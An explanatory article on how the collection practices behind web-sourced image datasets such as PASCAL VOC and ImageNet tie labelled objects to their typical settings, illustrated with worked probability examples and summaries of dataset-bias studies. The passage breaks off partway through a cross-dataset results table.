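# How collection practice ties objects to their settings in web-sourced image datasets

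## Object, setting and label: the terms and a worked example

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "dogsled" or "teapot". Engineers train it on a dataset of labeled pictures, and many large datasets draw their pictures from the web. The pictures in ImageNet, the best known of these datasets, came from search engines, and people checked the results.

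Pictures gathered this way for one label tend to share a setting as well as the labelled object, such as water around ships or snow around dogsleds. A classifier trained on them can get the label right from the water or snow without recognising the ship or sled, and it may then mislabel a ship in dry dock.

Three things can tie a label to its surroundings, and they are easy to confuse. The first is where the object is used in the world. People drive dogsleds almost only over snow. The second is the collection process. Photographers may prefer snowy scenes, search engines may rank typical pictures first, and a person checking the results may reject a photo of a sled leaning against a barn in summer. The third is the meaning of the label. A dogsled is a sled for dogs to pull, so its definition includes dogs but not snow.

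### What the program receives in training

A training example consists of a picture and a word. The program receives the picture as a grid of colour values and the word as a number from a fixed list. The example does not mark which pixels the word refers to. In a photograph labelled "dogsled", the sled may cover a tenth of the area, with snow, sky, dogs and a driver filling the rest, but the label applies to the whole picture.

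Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers fit the labels. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) sets this out for two categories. The training data consist of N pairs, each with a picture x and a label y that is +1 or −1. A model f with weights W turns each picture into a score. The loss for one picture is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the label times the score. It is large when the score has the wrong sign and shrinks towards zero as a score with the right sign moves further from zero. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss over all N pictures, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. With a thousand categories, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.1% and 0.7 for 50%.

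No term in this recipe refers to the object, so a model can lower its loss by using anything in the picture that helps predict the right label. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out more generally that a model can improve its performance by using any correlation between images and labels that generalises, and that backgrounds are a natural source of such correlations.

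In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the arrangement changed. People would normally go by shape, but the network had no way to infer that preference from the examples.

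An ordinary test would have missed this. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so the test pictures have their stars in the same corners as the training pictures. A model using any of the three rules could then reach high test accuracy.

### Context, core features and spurious cues

Context, or setting, means everything in a picture other than the labelled object, including the background, other objects, people and the weather. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) uses "environment" in much the same sense. A cue is any visible feature that helps to predict the label, whether it is part of the object or the setting.

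*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) divides visual features into core features, which are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features, which are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it, like the fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". For a dogsled, the runners and frame are core and the snow is spurious. How to draw the line for a class that names a whole scene is disputed.

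Singla and Feizi first told paid online workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the label. The workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable when its legs are out of sight. Singla and Feizi revised the instructions to ask whether the feature is part of the object.

Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition, which they take from earlier work by Khani and Liang. It treats the label, the core features and the spurious features as three random variables, with the label and the spurious features independent given the core features. Someone who already knows everything about the sled learns nothing further about the label from the snow. Singla and Feizi call even this definition incomplete, because there may be other confounding factors in practice.

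"Spurious" is an awkward word because statisticians use it differently, for a correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither affects the other, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable enough that one could use it to predict tides. In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly ask instead whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does social or ethical harm.

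Snow behind a dogsled is irrelevant to what a sled is, but it may still predict the label very well in new photographs from the same websites, and people also use it to recognize dogsleds. Singla and Feizi define spurious cues by relevance alone, so a cue can be spurious in their sense and still be highly reliable.

### A dogsled without the sled

This example uses invented numbers to show how well a classifier can do from context alone. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common classes, one of which is dogsled. Snow appears in 90% of the dogsled pictures and 2% of the rest. A group of dogs appears in 80% of the dogsled pictures and 1% of the rest. The model detects snow and dogs without error but cannot detect sleds.

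Bayes' rule gives the probability of "dogsled" most easily in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of cue 1 × likelihood ratio of cue 2 × …

A cue's likelihood ratio is its frequency inside the class divided by its frequency outside. For snow that is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, and for the dogs 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if snow and dogs occur independently, both within the dogsled pictures and within the rest, and the example assumes they do.

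| What the model detects | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of "dogsled" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Snow | 45 | 45 to 999 | about 4% |
| Snow and a group of dogs | 3,600 | 3,600 to 999 | about 78% |

Counting pictures gives the same answer. With 1,000 pictures per class, 720 dogsled pictures contain both snow and dogs, as do about 200 of the 999,000 other pictures. So 720 of the roughly 920 pictures with snow and dogs are from the dogsled class. This calculation doesn't use any information about whether a picture shows a sled.

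Training also steers such a model towards these probabilities. On a dogsled picture with snow and dogs, the loss is 6.9 if the model ignores both cues, 3.1 if it uses the snow and 0.24 if it uses both. Using both cues increases the loss on the 200 other pictures, where 78% for "dogsled" is too high. But the average loss over the whole dataset is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency, which is 78%.

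The independence assumption makes the probability somewhat too high, because some other classes, such as sled-dog breeds, probably show dogs in snow more often than they would by chance. If a group of dogs appeared in 5% of the snowy pictures outside the class, rather than 1%, the second likelihood ratio would drop from 80 to 16 and the probability from 78% to about 42%, which is still 420 times the starting value.

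If the sled is on grass with no dogs in sight, the missing cues are evidence against the dogsled label. Snow is missing from 10% of the dogsled pictures and 98% of the rest, a ratio of about 0.10. Dogs are missing from 20% and 99%, a ratio of about 0.20. Multiplied without rounding, the two ratios give about 1/48.5, so a model that can detect sleds needs evidence from the sled itself that is about 48.5 times stronger than if the setting were unknown. To reach even odds, the likelihood ratio from the sled must be 999 when the setting is unknown and roughly 48,500 on bare grass, while the snowy picture with dogs requires no evidence from the sled.

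The arithmetic is correct, and these are the best available answers for new pictures that resemble the dataset. They become unreliable when the dataset's frequencies differ from those in the pictures the classifier is used on. Suppose its users photograph their sleds all year round, so that snow appears in only 60% of their dogsled pictures. The absence of snow should then multiply the odds by about 0.41, but the model multiplies them by 0.10, which makes them about four times too low. A collection process that favours snowy pictures produces this error even if every label is correct.

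### Why the sled does not crowd out the snow

Under the formal definition, the snow would add no information about the label if the sled were perfectly visible. Photographs seldom show it that clearly. The sled may be small, half buried or hidden by the dogs, and in those cases the snow still provides some evidence about the label.

According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models trained by empirical risk minimisation tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features are noisier. Both conditions plausibly hold here, because snow is a large pale area that looks much the same in every picture, while a sled is a thin frame that changes shape with the viewpoint. Very large models are even more susceptible because they have enough capacity to memorise the few training pictures that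 lack the shortcut, without learning what a sled looks like.

Theorists have been slower than experimenters to study this problem. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) described the reliance on spurious correlations as "empirical folk wisdom" that only a few studies had modelled carefully. Proofs now exist for simple cases. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* analyses a two-layer network on artificial data with core and spurious features, and shows that ordinary training can fail to learn the core ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. In its model, the true rule is an exclusive-or, which holds when exactly one of two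 inputs is on.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the spurious feature and its error on test data. This implies that the spurious feature can help performance as long as the test data resemble the training data. The dogsled numbers show the same pattern.

These results come from small networks, linear regression and artificial data. They show that a training procedure can work correctly and still produce a model that relies more on the snow than on the object, but they don't show how much any particular ImageNet classifier does so. Standard training also has no step that would correct this reliance. As Singla and Feizi remark, it never explicitly teaches a model to tell core regions from spurious ones.

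### Context in human vision

People rely on context too, and for the same reason. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition* (2007), averaged hundreds of photographs that each had a keyboard in the centre. The average also showed a monitor and a table around the keyboard, although nobody had selected the photographs for them. The average of fire hydrant photographs had a much vaguer background, with little more than a ground plane. Another illustration shows a street scene with two dark blobs of the same shape, one turned by 90 degrees. Viewers report seeing a car and a pedestrian.

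Context can also make objects harder to detect. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, gave people the name of an object and then showed them a scene for 150 milliseconds, with a cue to one location. People had to decide whether the object at that location was the named one. Some objects broke the usual relations between objects and their surroundings. For example, a fire hydrant floated in the air, stood in a kitchen, sat on top of a mailbox or was larger than a building. People detected such objects more slowly and less accurately than the same objects in normal positions. The exception among the five kinds of violation was an object with the background showing through it.

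Psychologists have disagreed about how to explain this effect. Hollingworth and Henderson attributed the early findings to response bias, meaning that people lean towards the answer that suits the scene but perceive the object no differently. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, recount that later experiments found the effect again when people named the object freely. In their own experiments, people briefly saw an object in a scene and then reported its state, such as how far open a laptop had been. In pooled data from 116 participants, reports were less precise with an unsuitable scene than with a neutral one, but no more precise with a suitable scene. The effect was tiny, explaining about 0.2% of the variance.

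Using context is not in itself an error, for people or programs, and it may be the only way to identify a blurred shape on a road. Kattakinda and Feizi argue that people do not look to the surroundings when the object alone is enough, whereas classifiers use context indiscriminately. Their claim about people is too strong, since Biederman found that hydrants in odd places were hard to detect at a glance. But a glance of 150 milliseconds is a severe test, and someone with more time can still name a sled on a lawn. Geirhos and colleagues also cite several studies in which missing context affected human judgements far less than it affects the predictions of neural networks.

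## 2003 to 2010: building datasets from search queries and manual checks

A program that learns from labelled pictures needs someone to find the pictures and label them. In the early 2000s research groups did this on a small scale, usually for their own projects. To build ImageNet, which held millions of photographs by 2010, researchers entered words into search engines and paid workers to check the results. A dataset is web-sourced if its pictures were collected from the web in this way rather than taken for the dataset. A selection step is any stage at which some pictures are kept and others are dropped, from the photographer's choice of subject to the worker's vote. Each step can change how often an object appears in a given setting.

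### Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC

Li, Andreetto and Ranzato collected the Caltech 101 dataset in September 2003 and describe it in an archive entry, *Caltech 101* (2022). It has 101 categories with about 40 to 800 pictures each, though most have about 50. They also traced the outline of every object by hand, which is feasible for a few thousand pictures.

Many groups tested their recognition programs on Caltech-101. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues repeat the common criticism that its pictures have little clutter, the objects vary little in pose, and the collectors aligned the pictures by hand. Each picture shows a single object. Caltech-256, from 2007, has more categories and more variety in object size and position, but most of its pictures still show only one object.

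Some researchers tried to avoid manual checking. In *Learning object categories from Google's image search* (2005), Fergus, Fei-Fei and colleagues used only a category's name to search for images and trained a model on the raw results, many of which were unrelated to the category. They reported competitive performance on standard test sets.

PASCAL VOC was a yearly competition that began in 2005 with four classes and pictures from existing datasets. The 2006 edition included photographs from Microsoft Research in Cambridge. Researchers had taken these to show particular objects, so the objects tend to be large, central and well lit. For the 2007 edition, Everingham and colleagues got all their pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, because people who upload holiday photos don't have object recognition in mind.

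The organisers of the PASCAL VOC 2007 challenge wrote a list of search words for each of 20 classes by free association. Their program picked a random word, requested 100,000 matches from Flickr and downloaded one at random, then repeated this until it had 500,000 pictures. The organisers gathered annotators at the University of Leeds and showed them random pictures from this pool. The annotators went through 44,269 pictures and kept 9,963, in which they marked every object from the 20 classes.

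Many of the search words name a setting. Of the 22 words for "boat", seven name water or its edge: marina, beach, water, canal, river, stream and lake. None of the 22 names a boatyard, a trailer or a museum. Everingham and colleagues wanted general words to avoid portraits of single objects. A search for "living room", for example, returns pictures of chairs and sofas as they are arranged in a room. This worked well for the "person" class, which had practically meant "pedestrian" in earlier datasets. The 2007 pictures include people riding horses and sitting on buses.

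The same method has a drawback for boats, since a search for "lake" will mostly find boats on water. How much this matters is unclear, because all 20 classes drew on one pool of images and the annotators marked a boat wherever they found one, including in pictures from the search for "street".

The organisers also considered context in scoring the programs. They marked an object as "difficult" if it was small or blurred, or if people needed a lot of help from the surroundings to recognise it, and they left difficult objects out of the scoring. In one photograph of distant animals in a field, for example, they could not be certain that all the animals were cows, because sheep sometimes share the field. Programs were therefore not scored on objects that cannot be recognised without context, but they could still use context to recognise the others.

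### 80 Million Tiny Images

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman dropped the manual check in *80 million tiny images* (2008). They took all 75,846 non-abstract nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and sent each one to seven image search engines, including Google, Altavista and Flickr. Over eight months they downloaded 97,245,098 pictures. After they removed blank pictures and duplicates under the same word, 79,302,017 remained for 75,062 words, with a limit of 3,000 per word. They shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels so that the collection would fit on one hard disk.

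"80 Million Tiny Images" measures how often image search engines returned correct pictures, using hand-labelled results for 78 kinds of animals. It plots the share of correct pictures against search rank. Google and Altavista did best, and Cydral and Flickr did worst. The labels did not record the animals' surroundings.

Context matters even more at this size. Torralba and colleagues found that people were only 7% worse at naming a scene from a 32-by-32 colour picture than from one at full resolution. People could also identify many of the objects in the small pictures. Some of the smallest objects are unrecognisable when cut out and shown alone, and a program that learns from these pictures has no more information about them than people do. Torralba and colleagues concluded that people identify such objects almost entirely from context.

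### The ImageNet pipeline

ImageNet was designed as a large collection of full-size pictures checked by people. Its classes are WordNet's synsets, which are sets of synonyms that share one definition, so a river bank and a savings bank belong to different classes. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed for 500 to 1,000 pictures per synset for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets. They had so far collected 3.2 million pictures for 5,247 synsets, in 12 branches of WordNet such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 14,197,122 pictures for 21,841 synsets by August 2014.

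For each synset, the team first sent its synonyms to several search engines. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. An engine typically returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team needed more queries. If the definition of a synset contained a word from its parent synset, they added that word to the query. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets for those languages.

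Deng and colleagues translated the queries to collect more pictures and make them more diverse. The settings may also have become more varied, but they did not test this. The added English words only narrow down the object, and none of the queries includes a setting, such as indoors for a whippet or summer for a dogsled.

After removing duplicates, the team had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per synset. They needed that many because they estimated that only about 10% of web image search results are correct, so 10,000 candidates would yield about 1,000 correct images, the upper end of their target.

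Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did the checking. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures, with their backgrounds intact, along with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each picture contained an object of that kind. To keep the pictures diverse, Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to select pictures even if the object was partly hidden, there were several objects or the scene was cluttered.

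Because workers make mistakes and disagree, the team asked several of them about each picture. The number of votes depended on the class. For each synset, at least 10 workers voted on every picture in a random first sample. From these votes the team calculated how likely a picture was to be a good one after any given combination of votes. They then collected votes on the remaining pictures until the confidence reached a preset threshold. These are the values they give for two synsets:

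| Votes so far | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| One yes, one no | 46% | 49% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |

One "yes" vote gives 85% confidence that a picture shows a cat, and adding one "no" vote lowers this to 46%. Pictures that everyone recognises at once therefore enter the dataset after a few votes, while those that workers disagree about need more votes or are left out.

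An independent group checked pictures from 80 randomly chosen ImageNet synsets and found that 99.7% were correct on average. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test pictures from the ImageNet competition and found five errors, so 99.7% of those were also correct.

But this figure is the precision, the share of accepted pictures that show the right object. It doesn't count the correct pictures that workers rejected, so it would have been just as high if they had rejected every dogsled on grass.

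Deng and colleagues also tried to measure diversity. They averaged all the pictures of a synset, pixel by pixel, and saved the average as a compressed file. Varied pictures produce a smaller file because they average out to a grey blur, without the visible shape that similar pictures leave. They compared ImageNet with Caltech-101 on four animals, including the elephant and the platypus, and concluded that ImageNet was more diverse.

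This method detects objects that always sit in the same place well, but it is much less sensitive to a shared setting. A thousand photographs of sleds at different positions in the snow would average to a pale blur, which also compresses well, so the photographs could score as diverse.

### Choosing the 1,000 challenge classes

Researchers who mention training on ImageNet usually mean the smaller set of 1,000 classes that the project's competition used from 2010. The 2012 version, which is still the standard, has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

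The organisers drew synsets at random from those available in 2010 and then removed obscure ones by hand. No class could be an ancestor of another, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be in the list. In 2011 they changed 321 classes because a new task required programs to draw a box around the object. They removed "New Zealand beach" because it is unclear where a beach ends, although "seashore" is in the final list. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions.

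The choice of classes also affects which settings appear in a dataset, separately from any effect of photographers or search engines. Kattakinda and Feizi give the example of aeroplanes on water. ImageNet has only two classes for aeroplanes, "airliner" and "warplane", and neither usually floats. Seaplanes are fairly common but have no class, so a program trained on these classes would be given almost no images of aeroplanes on water.

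Images of a narrow class probably have more similar backgrounds than images of a broad one. Deng and colleagues found that programs recognised specific classes such as the polar bear more easily than general ones such as "mammal", which they attributed to "stronger visual coherence". They did not check how much of that coherence came from backgrounds, such as the ice around polar bears, rather than from the animals themselves.

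For the competition's validation and test sets, the team collected extra candidate pictures using the same queries and the same kind of vote as for the training pictures, then split them at random between the two sets. As with a random split of the stars and moons, such a test could miss a program's reliance on the setting.

The organisers knew about the problem, and Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the box-drawing task was meant to test whether programs had learned the appearance of the object itself "rather than its image context". A program that labels a photograph "dogsled" because of the snow should struggle to put a box around the sled, but the box only has to be roughly right, and knowing where sleds tend to sit in snowy photographs helps. The plain classification task, which became the standard measure, did not require a location.

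### Where the setting enters

Among these procedures, only PASCAL's word lists include terms for settings such as snow or water. Settings still enter the datasets because people and search engines choose whole pictures.

Photographers make the first choice about what enters a web-sourced dataset. When Everingham and colleagues downloaded pictures from Flickr without a search word, they judged subjectively that the results were overwhelmingly party scenes full of people. They write that most Flickr pictures are snapshots of occasions such as family holidays and birthdays, and that many objects appear only because they happened to be near the people. A dogsled gets into such a collection when somebody goes on a sledding trip, but probably not during the months it spends in a shed.

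People also prefer to picture an object from the angle at which it is easiest to recognise, which psychologists call its canonical view. A canonical view specifies only the angle, but angle and setting are hard to separate in practice, because a photographer who chooses the best side of a boat also decides how much of the harbour to include. Many web pictures are iconic images, which show one large, centred object from its usual angle. Torralba and colleagues noticed that objects in web images tend to be centred and fairly large.

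Russakovsky and colleagues found that in an average class of the competition, an object takes up 35.8% of the picture, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL. That still leaves nearly two thirds of the picture for everything else. Object size also varies widely between classes, and the 537 classes with the smallest objects average 24.1%, the same as PASCAL.

A search engine that matches words can find a picture only if someone has written the right word near it. Everingham and colleagues had trouble finding enough pictures of sheep and buses, and they could not tell whether Flickr users took few such photographs or didn't tag them.

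Some evidence on which words people choose comes from the ESP game, an online labelling game in which two players see the same picture and try to come up with the same word. Deng and colleagues found that the resulting labels cluster at the "basic level", such as "bird", with far fewer at the level of "sparrow" or "vertebrate". They attribute this to a general habit that the psychologists Rosch and Lloyd had described. If people caption their photographs in the same way, a picture of a sledding trip might carry the words "dogs" and "snow" but not "dogsled". The caption for a picture of a sled in a museum would probably include the object's name. The wording would then favour sleds without snow, so this step could even weaken the link, though nobody working on these datasets checked whether it did.

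The search engine then ranks the matches, which matters because the collector receives only the top of the list. The best-documented example comes from PASCAL, whose organisers collected pictures from Flickr in January 2007. Flickr returned recent pictures first, so the dataset had an above-average number of winter pictures and a great many Christmas trees, although nobody had searched for Christmas. The organisers had tried to limit the influence of the ranking by drawing at random from up to 100,000 matches, whereas ImageNet took the first few hundred to a thousand. For the 2008 edition, they added a random date to every query.

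This example shows that a ranking rule can change the settings in a dataset. It does not show that the rule ties a setting to a label, because extra winter pictures in all 20 classes would not make snow more typical of one class than another. To tie a setting to a label, the engine would have to treat classes differently. Kattakinda and Feizi state that a search for an object's name alone is more likely to return it in its common settings. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also argue that, unless the engine is biased, its results should represent the real world accurately. They do not account for photographers, who may not have taken pictures of sleds in sheds in the first place.

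In the last step, workers on Mechanical Turk sorted the pictures. Biederman and colleagues had found that objects in odd places are hard to spot at a glance, and workers who sort pictures for small payments have reason to be quick. A half-buried sled, for example, is easier to accept with a team of dogs in front of it than against a barn wall. The instructions covered hidden objects and cluttered scenes but did not ask workers to look out for unusual surroundings. Later audits measured some of the effects of the workers' choices on the dataset.

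### The selection formula

A small calculation shows how these steps add up. Take one class and one setting, such as dogsleds and snow. For each selection step, compare the share of snowy pictures that it keeps with the share of snowless pictures that it keeps. Then

odds of the setting in the dataset = odds in the world × ratio for step 1 × ratio for step 2 × …

where

ratio for a step = share kept with the setting / share kept without it.

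This is the odds form of Bayes' rule used in the first example. It is exact as long as the shares at each step are calculated from the pictures left after the previous steps. A ratio of 1 means that the setting has no effect at that step. A ratio below 1 means that the step favours unusual settings, as when a photographer takes a picture of a dogsled only if it is on a lawn.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a sled spends 40% of its time on snow. Out of 10,000 random moments, it is on snow in 4,000 and elsewhere in 6,000. People photograph and upload 10% of the snowy moments and 1% of the others, a ratio of 10. The search engine ranks 50% of the snowy photographs high enough for the collector to see them, and 25% of the others, a ratio of 2. Workers accept 90% of the snowy ones and 60% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. For simplicity, this example assumes that captions make no difference.

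| After this step | Ratio | On snow | Elsewhere | Share on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | – | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Photographed and uploaded | 10 | 400 | 60 | 87% |
| Ranked high | 2 | 200 | 15 | 93% |
| Accepted by workers | 1.5 | 180 | 9 | 95% |

The formula gives the same result. The odds in the world are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 10, 2 and 1.5 gives odds of 20, or a probability of 95%. All 189 pictures at the end show a dogsled, so someone checking the labels would find no mistakes.

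The workers have a larger effect than the last column suggests. They raise the share of pictures with snow by only two percentage points because they choose last, when hardly any snowless pictures are left, but they still remove 40% of those. If they had chosen first, with the same ratio of 1.5, they would have raised the share from 40% to 50%. The ratios measure each step's effect more fairly, because the final odds are the same whatever order the steps come in.

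The shortage of dogsled pictures without snow affects a classifier more than the surplus of pictures with it. Suppose, as before, that snow appears in 2% of the pictures in other classes. If the dogsled pictures matched the world, snow would multiply the odds of "dogsled" by 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, and bare ground would multiply them by 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61. After selection, the factors are about 48 and 0.05. Selection therefore makes snow about 2.4 times stronger as evidence for a dogsled and bare ground 12.6 times stronger as evidence against one. In a class of 1,300 training pictures, about 62 would show a sled without snow, and the classifier would have to learn from those what a sled looks like on its own.

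The calculation's starting point is partly a convention. The 40% counts every hour, including those the sled spends in a locked shed. Counting only the hours when somebody with a camera is near the sled would raise the starting share of snow and lower the photographers' ratio. The final odds would stay the same, but less of the result would be attributed to the photographers.

Whether the photographers' ratio is a problem also depends on how the classifier is used. An app that names the objects in people's holiday photos will receive pictures shaped by much the same habits, but a robot that tidies sheds in July will not. Only the steps that the users' pictures have not gone through cause an error. In the earlier dogsled example, snow appeared in 90% of the dataset's dogsled pictures and 60% of the users'. The odds are 9 and 1.5, so a combined ratio of 6 from such steps would account for the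 whole difference.

### Measured and inferred steps

None of the dataset papers from this period reports a measured value for any of these ratios. The papers report how often search results and accepted pictures were correct and how large the objects were, but they give no counts of settings before and after a step. It is an inference from scattered observations, like the Christmas trees, that photographers favour typical settings, that search engines rank pictures of them higher and that workers accept those pictures more readily. Even the first number, the share of time that an object spends in a setting, is a guess for nearly every class.

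The closest thing to a direct test came in 2023, when Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet without anyone looking at the pictures (*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*). They selected pictures from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures with accompanying text, using the text alone. The text had to contain a word from the synset and be similar enough to the synset's name and definition. This gave them 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 classes. They then compared the pictures within each class using CLIP, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. In almost two thirds of the classes, the new pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's.

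Their explanation fits the formula. If a collector sees only the text, and the text depends on what the object is and not on how the picture looks, then the chosen pictures are a fair sample of the class. In their notation, p(X | S = 1) ≈ p(X | Y = y), where X is the picture, S = 1 means that the collector selected it, and Y is the class. The ratio is then 1 for any setting. This is no longer guaranteed once a person or search engine uses the picture itself to make the selection.

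The argument depends on captions being neutral about the setting, and the museum sled is a reason to doubt that. Shirali and Hardt therefore tried another comparison, using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags that other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's pictures. For each of these texts, they looked for the LAION picture with the most similar text. The paired texts were nearly the same, yet the LAION pictures were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes, so the text alone cannot explain why ImageNet's pictures are so alike.

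The obvious explanation for ImageNet's narrower classes is a selection step that depended on the pictures themselves. Shirali and Hardt mainly suspect the human annotators, but they say that a search engine that analyses images could have had the same effect, and their comparison cannot separate the two. Part of the difference may also come from the source, since LAION draws on all kinds of web pages and these ImageNet pictures come from a site for personal photographs. LAION's selection also depended partly on the pictures, because its makers used CLIP to discard those that did not match their text well enough. If that filter also favoured typical pictures, the comparison understates how much ImageNet's own selection narrowed its classes.

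The comparison also doesn't show which features the ImageNet pictures share, because CLIP's similarity score depends on the object's pose and size and the photograph's style as well as the background. A class of sleds could score as more uniform because every sled is seen from the side, even if the pictures contain no more snow than before.

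## 2006 to 2014: first criticisms, and a dataset that searched for pairs of objects

Researchers were criticising image datasets before ImageNet existed. In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006), Ponce, Berg and eleven colleagues, including three of the PASCAL VOC organisers, reviewed the collections then in use. They complained that most collections showed objects at much the same size, position and angle, with little clutter around them. A program could exploit these regularities and then fail on ordinary photographs.

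### Caltech-101 averages and PASCAL backgrounds

For the review, Torralba averaged the pictures in each Caltech-101 class, as ImageNet's builders later did with their own classes. The objects within each class were so alike in position and pose that people could still recognise many of the classes from the averages.

A very crude program could exploit this too. It turned each picture into a small grey image, found the most similar training picture and copied its label. It did not locate the object, yet it got 16% of the pictures right, where guessing would get about 1%. A method designed for the dataset in 2004 got 17%. By 2006 the best programs reached about 60%, but the top three worked in completely different ways, and Ponce and colleagues doubted that the rising scores showed progress in modelling objects.

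Caltech-101 has plain backgrounds, so these results mostly concern pose and position. The PASCAL competition of 2005 used more realistic scenes. Most teams' programs worked from a description of the whole picture. They were good at deciding whether a picture contained an object such as a car, but bad at locating it. Ponce and colleagues therefore asked whether the programs were recognising the object or its background.

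Zhang, Marszalek, Lazebnik and Schmid experimented with a program that described a picture by its small patches of texture, ignoring their positions. The PASCAL organisers had marked the objects in the pictures, so Zhang's group could separate the patches on an object from those around it. The group then trained and tested the program on the surrounding patches alone.

PASCAL had two test sets that year, one from the same sources as the training pictures and a deliberately harder one from new sources, such as Google image search. The background was often enough to identify the category in the first set, but it was much less useful in the second, where the program did little better than chance on bicycles. Streets surround cars in any collection, so if objects and backgrounds were correlated only because they occur together in the world, the correlation should have carried over better. The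 result suggests that part of the correlation came from how people had collected the first set, though the second set also had more clutter and more varied poses.

Zhang's group also replaced the background patches around objects with patches from other, randomly chosen pictures. A program trained on the original backgrounds did drastically worse on the shuffled ones, but a program trained on shuffled backgrounds handled the original pictures about as well as one trained on the originals. Patches from the object alone gave the best results, and adding the real background did not improve them. Ponce and colleagues concluded that training on the most difficult pictures available usually helps. They also warned that programs of this type probably make poor use of context, so others might gain more from it.

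The review also covers ways to build datasets with less manual work, one of which could add to the correlation. Berg and Forsyth had collected 12,866 pictures from web pages about monkeys, of which 2,569 showed a monkey. Their program ranked the pictures by the words near them and by their similarity to sample pictures in shape, texture and colour. Of the top 500, 81% were correct. Ponce and colleagues point out that such a program benefits from monkeys often being in trees. In the selection formula, its ratio for greenery is probably above 1, because green surroundings help a monkey picture rank highly. The results also included monkeys in cages and indoors, so greenery was not required.

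### Guessing which dataset a picture comes from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, used a game to test the suspicion that datasets had distinctive characteristics. They showed colleagues three pictures from each of twelve datasets and asked them to match the pictures to the datasets. Most people in their labs got more than 75% right, but these were pictures that a program could tell apart especially easily.

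Torralba and Efros then trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from, using 1,000 random pictures from each dataset. The best version was right about new pictures 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures. Researchers later repeated the test on web-scale collections.

Some of this is unsurprising, since the datasets had different purposes. Some contained mostly city streets and others countryside, and the photographers ranged from professionals to amateurs. To control for such differences, Torralba and Efros cropped the cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had cars seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL had cars from unusual angles. The crops contain little background,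 so the objects themselves must also differ between datasets.

A dataset can be recognisable from details such as the Christmas trees in PASCAL without tying settings to labels. Torralba and Efros therefore also tested whether a program trained on one dataset worked on another.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

They used six datasets that all had labelled cars and people. Three were PASCAL, ImageNet and Caltech-101. The others were SUN09 and LabelMe, which contain whole scenes, and MSRC, a smaller set from Microsoft Research. They trained a classifier on each dataset to decide whether a picture contained a car, then tested it on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above those without.

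| Trained on | Score on the same dataset | Mean score on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
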